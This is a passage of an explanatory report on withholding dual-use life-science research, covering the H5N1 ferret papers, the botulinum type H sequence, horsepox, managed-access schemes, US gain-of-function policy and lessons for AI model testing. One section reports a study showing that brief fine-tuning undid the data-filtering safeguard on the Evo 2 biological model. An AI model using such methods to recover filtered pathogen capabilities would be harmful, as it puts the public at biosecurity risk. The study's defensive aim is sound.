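On 12 October 2011, couriers delivered the two manuscripts to eight board members, with instructions to destroy them after review. The other voting members soon joined the review, bringing the total to 22. They spent five and a half weeks on the papers, exchanging hundreds of emails and holding more than 24 hours of conference calls. On 21 November they unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details someone would need to repeat the experiments. The board had never recommended such a restriction.

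The members explained their reasoning in *Science* in January, in an article collected in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They judged the potential harm to be of an "unusually high magnitude", because a pandemic of a virus this deadly would be a catastrophe and the world was badly prepared for it. They thought the benefits and risks came mostly from different parts of the papers. Governments could learn from the result alone that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, while the methods would help somebody make such a virus. Publishing only the result would therefore keep much of the benefit and avoid much of the risk.

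Some members needed persuading. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist, disliked redaction at first because he feared a slippery slope, but he concluded that the work was too easy to repeat and that it would be wrong to "put a recipe out there". Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher, stressed that nobody could take the papers back after publication.

The board meant for some people to still have access to the details. When the government announced the recommendation on 20 December, it said it was working on secure access for people with a legitimate need, such as scientists who monitor flu in the wild. According to NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012), the journals' editors agreed to consider redacted papers only if the relevant flu researchers could get the full versions.

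On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a 60-day moratorium on experiments to make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals, and on further work with the new viruses. It eventually lasted a year. The moratorium allowed time to debate the research, but it did not settle what should happen to the two finished papers.

### The case for publishing everything

The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people together in Geneva on 16 and 17 February to discuss the papers. Participants, most of them academic flu researchers, read the full and redacted versions under tight security. They preferred full publication after somebody had reviewed the safety of further work and prepared a plan to explain the research to the public.

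They argued mainly that the details would help countries spot dangerous changes in wild viruses. If a surveillance laboratory knew which mutations mattered, it could raise the alarm when it found some of them in a poultry flock. Fouchier said affected countries should then act aggressively to stamp out the outbreak. Even if they failed, he argued, researchers could already have tested vaccines and drugs against similar viruses, which might save months.

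Fouchier also thought the danger was small. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports his view that terrorists had much easier options. He and two colleagues added that similar methods were already in the scientific literature, so an attacker did not need their paper.

Both arguments have weaknesses. Keim doubted that surveillance was good enough to catch an emerging virus in time, or that existing vaccines and drugs could stop it. A list of mutations is of little use to a country that rarely tests its poultry. Enemark argues that even if the methods were already public, a paper gathers scattered information in one place, much as the answer key to a weapons test does.

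People on both sides agreed that the work relied on familiar techniques. Casadevall thought this made the recipe more dangerous because more people could follow it, while the WHO group thought it made redaction pointless because knowledgeable scientists could work out what was missing. Either could be right, depending on the attacker's skill. Removing the methods would do little to stop an experienced flu virologist, but it might well stop someone who would not know how to fill the gaps.

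### Why couldn't selected scientists have the details?

The government asked the board to meet again about three months after announcing the secure channel. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, said officials had led members to believe the channel was possible. At the second meeting, they told him that "various legal and security impediments" ruled it out, according to GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012).

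One impediment was export law. The attempt to protect the papers brought them under its controls:

1. Basic research is normally exempt from export controls, provided that scientists share the results openly.
2. The two teams agreed to let only some people see their full results.
3. They were therefore no longer sharing openly, and the exemption lapsed.
4. Scientists now needed a licence to send the details to colleagues abroad, including the very people the channel was for.

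The American and Dutch governments had to grant special licences before the foreign experts at the board's March meeting could read the new manuscripts. The experts read printed copies and had to hand them back.

Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, told the board that export rules and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set up selective sharing quickly. Under those laws, a health ministry that received the confidential details might have to release them to anyone who asked.

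The WHO group had also asked who would choose the recipients, by what criteria, and who would enforce secrecy, and it found no workable answers. The people with the strongest case for seeing the details worked in many laboratories across several continents. Sharing the details with each additional laboratory would do more for public health but also make a leak more likely.

Redaction could have damaged international cooperation too. In 2011, after years of negotiation, WHO members had agreed a framework for sharing flu virus samples and the benefits of research on them. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, were likely to see redaction as rich countries keeping the results to themselves. Enemark notes that secrecy might lead other governments to suspect a weapons programme.

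A secure channel might still be possible. The WHO group said only that nobody could build one fast enough for these two papers, and that the world might need one in future. By the board's later account, officials told it in March that they had not yet found a mechanism but were still looking, which is less final than what Imperiale remembered. But the board had to vote the next day, so in practice it could only recommend publishing a paper in full or not at all.

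### The second vote

The board met in private on 29 and 30 March 2012. Members had two hours to read the revised manuscripts in silence while about 60 officials and administrators looked on. They then heard from both scientists, reportedly questioning Fouchier for two hours, and received a classified security briefing. All 18 members who voted recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

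NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on each side. The majority thought Fouchier's paper would not enable misuse in the near term, because the virus did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also gave more weight to the benefits for surveillance and to the harm that withholding the paper could do to international cooperation.

The minority thought the paper was "immediately and directly enabling", and that the virus appeared as harmful as the natural strain it came from. They accepted that the data might help surveillance eventually, but not soon, because existing systems were too slow to catch a fast-spreading virus. They also worried that health officials might focus on the laboratory mutations and miss different ones arising in nature.

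The two groups had read the same manuscript, heard the same speakers and used the same checklist for weighing risks and benefits. They still disagreed about how dangerous the virus was and how much danger was acceptable. The board later admitted that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments".

### Did the papers change, or did the board?

| | Late 2011 | March 2012 |
|---|---|---|
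| Methods and data | In both manuscripts | Still in both manuscripts |
| Harm to ferrets from Fouchier's virus | Unclear to some readers | No deaths among ferrets infected through the air |
| Benefit to public health | Real, but smaller than the risk | Greater, in the majority's view |
| Practical options | Publish, redact or withhold | Publish or withhold |
| Advice on Kawaoka's paper | Redact (unanimous) | Publish (unanimous) |
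| Advice on Fouchier's paper | Redact (unanimous) | Publish after clarifications (12 to 6) |

The manuscripts had changed fairly little and still contained the methods that the board had wanted to remove. The authors explained the benefits and safety measures more fully, and Fouchier made clear that his virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the animals' airways. In *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, Charatsis infers that the revisions mostly removed certain wording and stressed the value of the work.

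Fouchier's clarification corrected an exaggerated impression that he had helped create. But it was less reassuring than it sounds, because natural H5N1 also killed ferrets only when researchers gave it to them directly, yet it was still killing people. David Relman, a microbiologist who voted against publication, said he had seen no data that convinced him the new virus was less harmful than the natural one.

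Kawaoka's paper is better evidence that the board's judgment had changed. His virus had always been a hybrid with a milder strain, but the board voted unanimously in March to publish the paper in full, after no member had voted to do so in November. The March majority included Osterholm and the five others who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper. By then the members had distinguished the two cases more carefully, which they might have done in November if they had heard from the authors in person.

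The new evidence included unpublished findings from outside the papers about H5N1 in the wild, which made the mutation data look more useful for surveillance. The classified briefing also helped persuade the majority, according to Senate testimony reported by *Science* and summarised by the Virtual Biosecurity Center. Because the briefing is secret, outsiders can't judge whether it should have persuaded them.

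The loss of the secure channel probably mattered at least as much. In a short statement after the vote, the NSABB (2012) said that "additional information" had changed its calculation of risks and benefits, and did not mention that redaction had become impractical. But CIDRAP News' *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reports that Imperiale called the lack of any way to share the papers selectively a major factor. Keim and several other members said that they would still have preferred controlled access. So some members may have voted to publish only because they thought it was better than suppressing the paper altogether, not because they had come to think redaction was wrong.

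The board still advised against adding information to Fouchier's paper that would help someone make a virus both highly lethal and airborne. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) suggests that this referred to a further result he had mentioned at the meeting. No journal, reviewer or surveillance laboratory was expecting this information, so leaving it out was much easier than removing something already in the manuscript.

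### Osterholm's complaint

Two weeks after the vote, somebody leaked a six-page letter from Osterholm to Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for the board. He wrote that the agenda and the choice of speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", although he did not suggest a sinister motive. He thought officials had been more interested in getting the government out of a difficult position than in weighing the risks. The fullest account is *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) from CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's own research centre publishes.

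His most serious criticism was about the board's choice of experts. The specialists who told the board how hard the experiments would be to repeat did the same kind of research themselves, so a decision to restrict it would have affected them. He said the board also didn't hear from people who control outbreaks on the ground, some of whom had told him that the data would change little without a lot more money. He called the security briefing incomplete and even "useless", partly because it left out the risk that careless scientists would repeat the work in unsafe laboratories. He warned that the board had only put off the problem, because Fouchier's further result would soon raise all the same questions.

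According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), Patterson replied that officials had not tried to steer the board towards a "right answer". She said she had sent members the draft agenda on 21 March and found no comments from Osterholm. She added that officials from the US Department of Agriculture and the WHO had represented surveillance and control, and that many members had told her the briefing was thorough. The members were also experts themselves, she said, chosen for their ability to give impartial advice.

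Patterson's reply makes deliberate manipulation look unlikely, but it doesn't address the conflict of interest. Members could hardly judge from general expertise how easily a stranger could repeat specialised flu work, and the people best placed to tell them had a stake in the answer. The NIH also had a stake, because it had paid for both studies, ran the board and funded some members' research. Imperiale admitted that the risk of offending his funder had crossed his mind, though he said he had voted according to his conscience. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute for infectious diseases, called the idea of revenge against members "preposterous", and he may well have been right, but members could still worry about it.

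### A licence to publish

The US government accepted the board's advice on 20 April, and *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May. Fouchier also needed permission from his own government.

The American debate had surprised Dutch officials. According to van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, they saw an export licence as their only available instrument. European Union rules required a licence to send certain information about listed pathogens outside the bloc, and H5N1 was on the list. No European government had applied the rules to a scientific manuscript before it went to a journal. The timing mattered because *Science* is an American journal, and the US Constitution would protect its right to publish the paper once Fouchier had formally submitted it.

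Fouchier called the export licence requirement censorship and at first planned to ignore it, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012). The maximum penalty for doing so was six years in prison or a €78,000 fine. He applied for a licence under protest on 24 April and received it three days later. *Science* published the paper in June.

Erasmus Medical Center went to court over whether Fouchier had needed an export licence. The EU rules exempt "basic scientific research" and information already in the public domain, and Fouchier claimed both exemptions. In September 2013 a district court rejected both claims, holding that making a virus airborne was a practical goal and that the results were new even if the methods were not, since *Science* had been willing to publish them. In mid-2015 an appeal court annulled that ruling on a technicality,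 because Fouchier had received his licence and so had suffered no harm that a court could remedy. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that the judgment left its export controls in place. It remained unsettled whether those controls should apply to research papers.

Export control is poorly suited to this kind of decision. Charatsis cites an estimate that Dutch scientists publish around 100 papers a year on listed pathogens, so licensing them all would take a lot of work. The licensing system also limited the government to two choices, blocking the paper or letting the whole world read it.

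Enemark proposes a permit to send the full paper only to named recipients. The permit would cover everyone on the list, which would solve the legal problem that blocked the American channel. But he would also send a copy to every country that has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, to show that nobody was hiding a weapons programme. With so many governments holding copies, the details might not stay secret for long.

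### Review at the last minute

Relman said that nobody on the board wanted to discuss such questions "at the eleventh hour and fifty-ninth minute". By October 2011 the viruses existed, Fouchier had announced his result and the manuscripts were with the journals. The board could no longer affect how the teams did the work, and any restriction meant withholding material the scientists had expected to publish.

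The NIH, which commissioned the experiments, had a much better opportunity to address misuse five years earlier. The experiments fell into at least two of the Fink report's categories. But Robert Webster, a virologist on the 2006 panel that asked for the research, recalled that the panel paid close attention to laboratory safety, while concerns about misuse "didn't really surface". If they had, the NIH could have asked whether a milder hybrid like Kawaoka's would answer the scientific question. It could also have made a publication plan part of the grant. And it could have started on the export licences and the list of approved readers while there was still time to find out whether a secure channel would work.

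Early review is limited because nobody knows the results in advance. Respected virologists had thought that H5N1 could never spread through the air between mammals, so a panel in 2006 might have considered the project harmless. A rule based on the type of experiment avoids this problem because it applies whether or not anyone expects the experiment to succeed, but it also covers a lot of harmless work. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013) warned that stricter screening before funding could reduce both the number and the quality of studies.

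On 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting, the government released a policy along these lines, the first of several on such research. It required agencies to check the projects they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins for seven kinds of experiment, and to agree with scientists on ways to reduce the risks, including how to communicate the results. If those measures weren't enough, an agency could request voluntary redaction, classify the work or stop funding it. According to a footnote, restricting publication might make the work subject to export law.

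Keim objected that the policy didn't require review by anyone disinterested. An agency that wanted an experiment done and a scientist who hoped to publish it could still decide for themselves how dangerous it was.

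## Has withholding biological data worked since then?

In 2013, the year after the two bird flu papers appeared in full, a medical journal published the discovery of a new poison without its genetic sequence, which biologists normally make public with such a finding. The authors proposed leaving it out themselves, without being asked by any government board.

### A toxin without its sequence

Certain bacteria make botulinum toxins, the most poisonous substances known. Scientists had sorted these toxins into seven types, A to G, according to which antitoxin neutralises them. Then a team investigating a case of botulism in a baby found a bacterium that made type B and a second, unfamiliar toxin. In mice, neither a mixture of the separate antitoxins nor the US Army's antitoxin against all seven types neutralised the second toxin, according to *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a review of the field.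 The team named this toxin type H, apparently the first new type in four decades.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team then asked the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* to publish their two papers without depositing the toxin's sequence in a public database, since the sequence might make the toxin easier for an attacker to obtain. The journal agreed because nobody had yet developed an antitoxin.

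Casadevall, Imperiale, Keim, Osterholm and Relman had all sat on the board that reviewed the bird flu papers. They discussed the decision with the virologist Lynn Enquist in *mBio*, a journal that Casadevall edited. They considered the redaction a responsible precedent, but thought it left many questions open and wanted journals, scientists and governments to agree on standards for such cases.

It was unclear who would look for a treatment once the sequence was withheld. The lack of an antitoxin was an equally strong reason to hide the sequence from attackers and to share it with more laboratories.

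Other laboratories that studied the bacterium disagreed with the original team about the sequence and the antitoxins. The withholding ended in December 2014, when a team led by scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration published its genome in *Draft Genome Sequence of Bivalent Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060* (Gonzalez-Escalona, Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues, 2014). They described the toxin as a mosaic of types F and A. Other researchers reported that the existing antitoxin against type A neutralised it. *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* reports further tests and notes that the original team's research antitoxin had failed even in large excess, while later work succeeded with antitoxins against types A and B together.

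The original team was partly right, though. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins* reports that the antitoxins neutralise this toxin much less efficiently than they neutralise the standard toxins. The journal had withheld the sequence because it believed there was no treatment, when in fact the toxin was treatable but unusually hard to treat.

The sequence stayed unpublished for a little over a year. No attack with this toxin is publicly known from before or after the sequence's release, so nobody can say whether withholding it prevented anything. The drawback is easier to see, because for that year officials had to reckon with a poison that supposedly had no antidote, and few people could correct them. Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution about an information hazard can make it harder to work out how dangerous it is. They quote a later commentary in which Keim called it "unethical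 to impede research competitors for personal, professional, or commercial motives".

Lewis and colleagues mainly blame the missing sequence, but a laboratory tests an antitoxin on the toxin itself, which it can get from the bacterium. If the team had sent the bacterium to two or three government laboratories before publication, those laboratories might have corrected the mistake without anyone having to publish the sequence.

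### Horsepox

Four years later another journal had to decide whether to publish a paper about a virus. David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA, hoping to use it as a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics objected that the same approach might help somebody recreate smallpox. That virus now exists only in two official stores, and few people under 50 have been vaccinated against it. The dual-use research committee at the journal, *PLOS ONE*, reviewed the paper and judged that the benefits outweighed the risks, and the journal published it in January 2018.

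The review came late, as it had with the bird flu papers. Evans had already told the World Health Organization about the result, and newspapers had reported it in 2017, so redaction could have protected only the technical details.

The journal withheld data on botulinum toxin, while *PLOS ONE* published the horsepox method, and the size of the hazard does not easily explain the difference. The toxin does not spread from person to person, and Lewis and colleagues think its worst realistic use is as a weapon of terror, because even state weapons programmes struggled to distribute lethal toxins widely. Smallpox is contagious and killed about 30% of the people it infected.

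A better explanation is that the authors got what they wanted in both cases. The botulism team asked to leave something out, and Evans's team did not. American policy makes this outcome likely. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the results of basic research should be unrestricted unless the government classifies them. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* describes this as a choice between open publication and classification, with nothing in between unless export controls apply. Classification was impractical for the bird flu work because the scientists had done it in unclassified laboratories. The directive binds the government, but authors can still withhold something voluntarily.

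### Who gains more from the information?

Lewis and colleagues want scientists to compare how much a disclosure would help well-intentioned people with how much it would help attackers, and then to disclose in whatever way leaves attackers at the greatest disadvantage. They think that asking scientists to choose between openness and secrecy is the wrong way to pose the problem.

They offer several rules of thumb for judging how much a piece of information adds to what an attacker can already find:

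- If a project needs several pieces of knowledge, the hardest one to discover is the most dangerous to publish. A rival baker who already has the flour, the starter and the oven gains most from the one step he could never get right.
- Information is more dangerous if it can take the place of something else the attacker lacks, such as money or equipment.
- A harmless fact can become dangerous later, for instance when a technique that it depends on becomes cheap.

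Whether a fact is worth hiding also depends on who the likely attackers are. If the only plausible ones are a few capable states, hiding a fact that is easy to discover achieves little, since they will discover it themselves. If there are many unskilled attackers, hiding even an easy fact may stop most of them.

Their test gives different results for the toxin and for mousepox, another case they examine. In 2001 Australian researchers who were trying to control mouse populations reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. This raised the worry that the same change might let smallpox evade its vaccine. The Australian government thought publication was safer, partly because another group might otherwise repeat the accident with a contagious virus. Some experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that the world needed smallpox drugs as well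 as a vaccine. Lewis and colleagues don't say that the paper should have stayed secret, but they think publishing it needed a much stronger justification than releasing the toxin's sequence.

The bird flu papers are a harder case because the wild virus is also a threat, and hiding the mutations from a terrorist might hinder efforts to stop it.

Lewis and colleagues advise that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a danger does more harm than overestimating it. This rule fits badly with their own example of the botulism team, whose caution prolonged the uncertainty. They partly answer this by adding that information that clarifies how large a hazard is is very valuable. So a scientist who withholds something because its danger is unclear should also arrange for somebody to find out how dangerous it is.

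They share Bostrom's worry that secrecy can draw attention to what it hides, especially when it comes late. Public alarm can also draw attention to the danger. They cite a history in which the international ban on germ weapons led Japan to believe that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and a report that American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme.

They suggest three measures between full disclosure and silence: checking who gets the information, not advertising how a finding could be misused, and writing in the field's ordinary jargon. Jargon offers less protection now, since anyone can ask a language model to explain it.

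### How often do journals refuse?

Most journals have no written policy for assessing dual-use risks, according to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*. Its list of famous disputes runs from the 1918 influenza virus through H5N1 and H7N1, two bird flus, to horsepox. In every case, editors, journal committees or outside advisers eventually favoured publication. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* likewise finds that editors have almost always published gain-of-function papers in full. They usually ask the authors for more about their safety measures, and often print an editorial about the work's scientific value.

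The record is less one-sided than it looks, because disputes become well known only when there is a paper to argue about. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who got a surprising and possibly dangerous result, threw out their virus stocks and published nothing, but nobody can count these cases.

A count of rejected papers would also be weak evidence that withholding works, because authors can submit elsewhere. Two other journals had turned down the horsepox paper before *PLOS ONE* accepted it. One editor's refusal delays publication, but prevents it only if every other editor refuses too. This is a good argument for shared standards, and for deciding whether to publish before anyone writes a manuscript.

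*A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, a proposal from August 2026, is meant to do both. It recommends that institutions and journals review sensitive manuscripts before authors formally submit them. It also calls for publishers, funders and security agencies to work out criteria for redacting a method or delaying its release.

### A secure channel, 13 years late

In 2012 the American government could not set up a way to share the bird flu methods with selected scientists. In October 2025 a company and a nonprofit set one up for a different paper.

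Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere worked with four companies that make DNA to order, testing and improving the software that checks orders for dangerous sequences. Their paper appeared in *Science*, according to *The Paraphrase Project*. Some of the data and code behind it could help someone evade the checks. Microsoft's own account, *When AI Meets Biology*, says that some of the people the team consulted urged full transparency so that others could reproduce and build on the work, and some urged restraint.

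The team's answer was to publish the paper and hand the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that works on reducing catastrophic risks from biology. The arrangement works like this:

1. The authors sorted the material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries up to the most sensitive software.
2. A researcher who wants some of it applies to IBBIS, giving a name, an institution and a purpose.
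3. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist with a relevant project.
4. Successful applicants sign an agreement, including a promise of confidentiality, before they receive anything.

The scheme also has rules for moving material to a less restricted tier when it becomes safe, and for passing the collection to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely. *Science* accepted the arrangement, which Microsoft believes was a first for a leading journal.

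| Case | What the authors withheld | Who could get it | Who decided | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botulinum toxin "type H", 2013 | The toxin's sequence | Laboratories that obtained the bacterium could read it for themselves | The authors, with the journal's consent | Another team published the genome in December 2014 |
| Horsepox, 2018 | Nothing | Everyone | The journal, on its committee's advice | Full publication |
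| DNA-order screening, 2025 | Sensitive data and code | Applicants whom IBBIS approves | The authors and IBBIS, with the journal's consent | Controlled access, with no fixed end |

The IBBIS scheme settles the questions about recipients and enforcement that the WHO group could not settle in 2012. It helped that the authors wanted the restriction and designed it before publication. The problem was also easier, because the bird flu details were for surveillance laboratories in many countries, while the people who most need the Microsoft material are a much smaller group who write or study screening software. The companies in the project also already had the improvements.

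Some of the old difficulties remain. Under a confidentiality agreement, IBBIS can take action against someone who leaks a file, but it can't get the file back. The authors rated the hazard of their own material, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they rated it too high. An applicant in another country may still need an export licence if export law covers the material.

Whether the scheme has worked depends largely on how much researchers use it. If nobody applies, or if approval takes a year, it amounts to redaction. The relevant figures are the numbers of applications, approvals and refusals, the waiting time, and how many outside teams manage to repeat the work.

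### Grading data and grading tools

Biologists already run managed access on a large scale, but to protect privacy. NIH keeps some genetic data from human volunteers under controlled access and sets security standards for the scientists who use it. In December 2025, NIH proposed extending these protections, and it was still considering the proposal in November 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes. Biologists are therefore familiar with applications, approvals and secure storage. Leaks of this data are less dangerous, however, because they harm the people in the dataset but cannot start an epidemic.

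*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares two proposals from early 2026 that would apply the same idea to biology that could be misused. The first, a policy article in *Science*, covers biological data. The second, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), covers AI models that predict or design biological sequences, and would base access to each tool on its risk. The August 2026 national framework also includes secure platforms for high-risk datasets, with graded access and a record of who used what.

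It matters whether a government controls the data or the model, because developers have tried controlling a model's data while giving away the model. Evo 2 is an open-weight model that learned from DNA sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. Its developers left viruses that infect humans out of the training data, hoping the model would then be no help with those viruses. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson) reports a test of this safeguard on the 7-billion-parameter version.

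The researchers briefly trained the model further on related viruses. After 50 steps, which took less than an hour on a single H100 chip, it could predict the sequences of the excluded viruses about as well as it predicted harmless sequences of a kind it had trained on. Some of the ability had been there even before this extra training. By reading the model's internal signals instead of its final output, the researchers could predict the effects of mutations about as well as with another, unfiltered model.

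This looks very different from the result that O'Brien and colleagues got with language models, which resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining after their developers had filtered the data. The most likely reason is that viruses are related to each other, so a model that has learned the patterns in one family has learned much of what it needs for a related one. A fact about laboratory practice, however, may appear only in the documents that the filter removed. The comparison is only rough, because the tests also differed.

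Wei and colleagues are careful not to overstate the danger this shows. The model's predictions about mutations had a correlation of only around 0.2 with the measured effects, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is far too low to rely on. Their data on disease severity came only from influenza A. The experiment shows that the safeguard is weak, and that the capability it was meant to block was still limited.

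Leaving a virus out of a model's training set doesn't stop people from getting its sequences. The sequences were still in public databases, and anyone could download them and train the model on them. Controlling access to the data would make this harder, but only for data that are not public yet, and the genomes of most known pathogens have been public for years. For those pathogens, keeping the model on its developer's servers is more promising, because users then can't retrain it or read its internal signals without permission.

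### American rules since 2012

In 2014 a companion to the March 2012 policy gave universities and other institutions the same duty as funding agencies to look for risky experiments. Lewis and colleagues point out that hazardous work could easily fall outside the listed pathogens and types of experiment. Mousepox, for example, was not among the listed pathogens.

In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House went further and paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing such work. Before the government funded any project likely to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous, a panel of officials reviewed it.

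After COVID-19 many politicians wanted tighter rules, partly because of American-funded research on bat viruses in Wuhan. In May 2024 the Biden administration combined the earlier policies and extended special review to more experiments, though fewer than it had first proposed, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The new rules were due to take effect in May 2025, but that month President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a policy to replace them within 120 days.

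The replacement took more than 14 months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, drops the list of pathogens and bans federal funding for experiments based on what they might produce. It names seven outcomes, including making an agent more harmful or easier to spread, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. The ban applies if one of these outcomes is the aim or a substantial risk of the experiment, and if it could seriously harm society.

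The horsepox experiment would probably fall under the last of those outcomes, but the ban would not have stopped it, because a private company paid for it and it took place in Canada. According to the policy, stopping privately funded research would require new legislation. The policy also exempts purely computational work, unless it involves a country or organisation on a government list of concern.

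If an experiment might lead to one of the seven outcomes but probably won't, the funding agency must send it to a new independent body. The body's members will be publicly named and must have no conflicts of interest. This addresses Keim's complaint about the 2012 policy. The body may also audit up to a quarter of the projects whose scientists declared that there was nothing to review. A scientist or institution can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years for breaking the rules, or for failing to notice and report that an experiment has unexpectedly produced a banned result.

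The boundary between banned and reviewable work is vague. Work with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome can't be funded, while work with a "non-trivial likelihood" of one must be reviewed, and the policy doesn't quantify either term. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology objects that broad definitions will hold back work on outbreaks. Its strategy chief told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

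The policy is much less strict about publication. An information hazard is one of the harms that can bring an experiment within its scope, and a scientist's plan for reducing the risks can include warning a journal before submitting a paper. If the review body required this warning, scientists and journals could settle what to publish years before the manuscript existed. But under the policy, journals only "should consider" setting up a review procedure. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), adds that the policy is not meant to impede publication.

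The policy doesn't create a channel for sharing redacted details. It also leaves export controls unchanged, so sharing a method selectively could still bring it under those controls, as in 2012.

Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to publish instructions for institutions. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that the projects NIH has flagged will stay paused until the agency's own requirements are ready. Harvard Medical School's list, with entries up to 16 November, still showed those requirements as pending. The pause covers 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Critics quoted in the report point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the paused work was on antibodies.

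## Which life-science precedents carry over to tests of AI models?

Some people who test AI models already use life-science precedents to defend their publishing decisions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the on-screen trial with beginners, acknowledges that its results create an attention hazard. It justifies publishing them under a principle of "informed openness", citing a 2023 NSABB report.

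Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, recommend borrowing much more from the life sciences. Biologists have spent decades working out which research is most dangerous, and Pannu and colleagues want AI testers to learn from that work and its failures. For example, many rules relied on lists of pathogens, which were easy to follow but missed new threats. Pannu and colleagues would therefore test what a model can help someone do, whatever the pathogen.

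Biologists designed their rules for laboratory work and scientific papers. Tests of AI models have different authors and readers, so each rule needs to be assessed separately.

### Does publishing help attackers or defenders?

In 2019 AI researchers who argued about openness mostly borrowed their ideas from computer security, where publishing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, objected that nobody could assume the same of AI research. In their account, the balance depends on three things:

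- whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway
- whether attackers could understand and apply it
- whether a defence exists, and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it.

When a software flaw is published, the maker can usually write a patch and send it to users. A vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute, and published knowledge can do little to improve defences against nuclear weapons because hardly any exist.

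Shevlane and Dafoe did not count "someone else will publish it" as a reason to publish. If every team reasoned that way, they would all publish things that each would rather have kept private.

Their questions have different answers for different parts of a test. The answer key to a test of weapons knowledge might help an attacker, but a defender can use it for little besides checking the marking. The score helps defenders a great deal because it can show a developer that a model needs stronger protections, while an attacker can use it only to choose a model.

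### Nine months with GPT-2

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019, is the best-known early attempt to hold back an AI system for fear of misuse. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse. It first released the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, then larger ones in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November.

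Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI used the time to look for misuse, monitoring online forums and giving four outside organisations early access for research. OpenAI found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no sign that they were able to do so. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and Solaiman and colleagues attribute it to media coverage of the first announcement. The warning therefore seems to have created a short-lived attention hazard.

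Meanwhile, students at two universities had copied the model. One student decided not to publish his version after talking to other researchers. Another group released theirs, partly to show that it was possible. By November OpenAI had concluded that secrecy would no longer work, because motivated people could reproduce the largest model from what was already public.

This is weak evidence that the delay prevented harm. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not easily observe governments or sophisticated criminals, and GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing. The delay did give researchers time to study the model before everyone had it, but a leak can cut such a delay short. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion planned to offer it online before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

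### 40,000 molecules, none of them published

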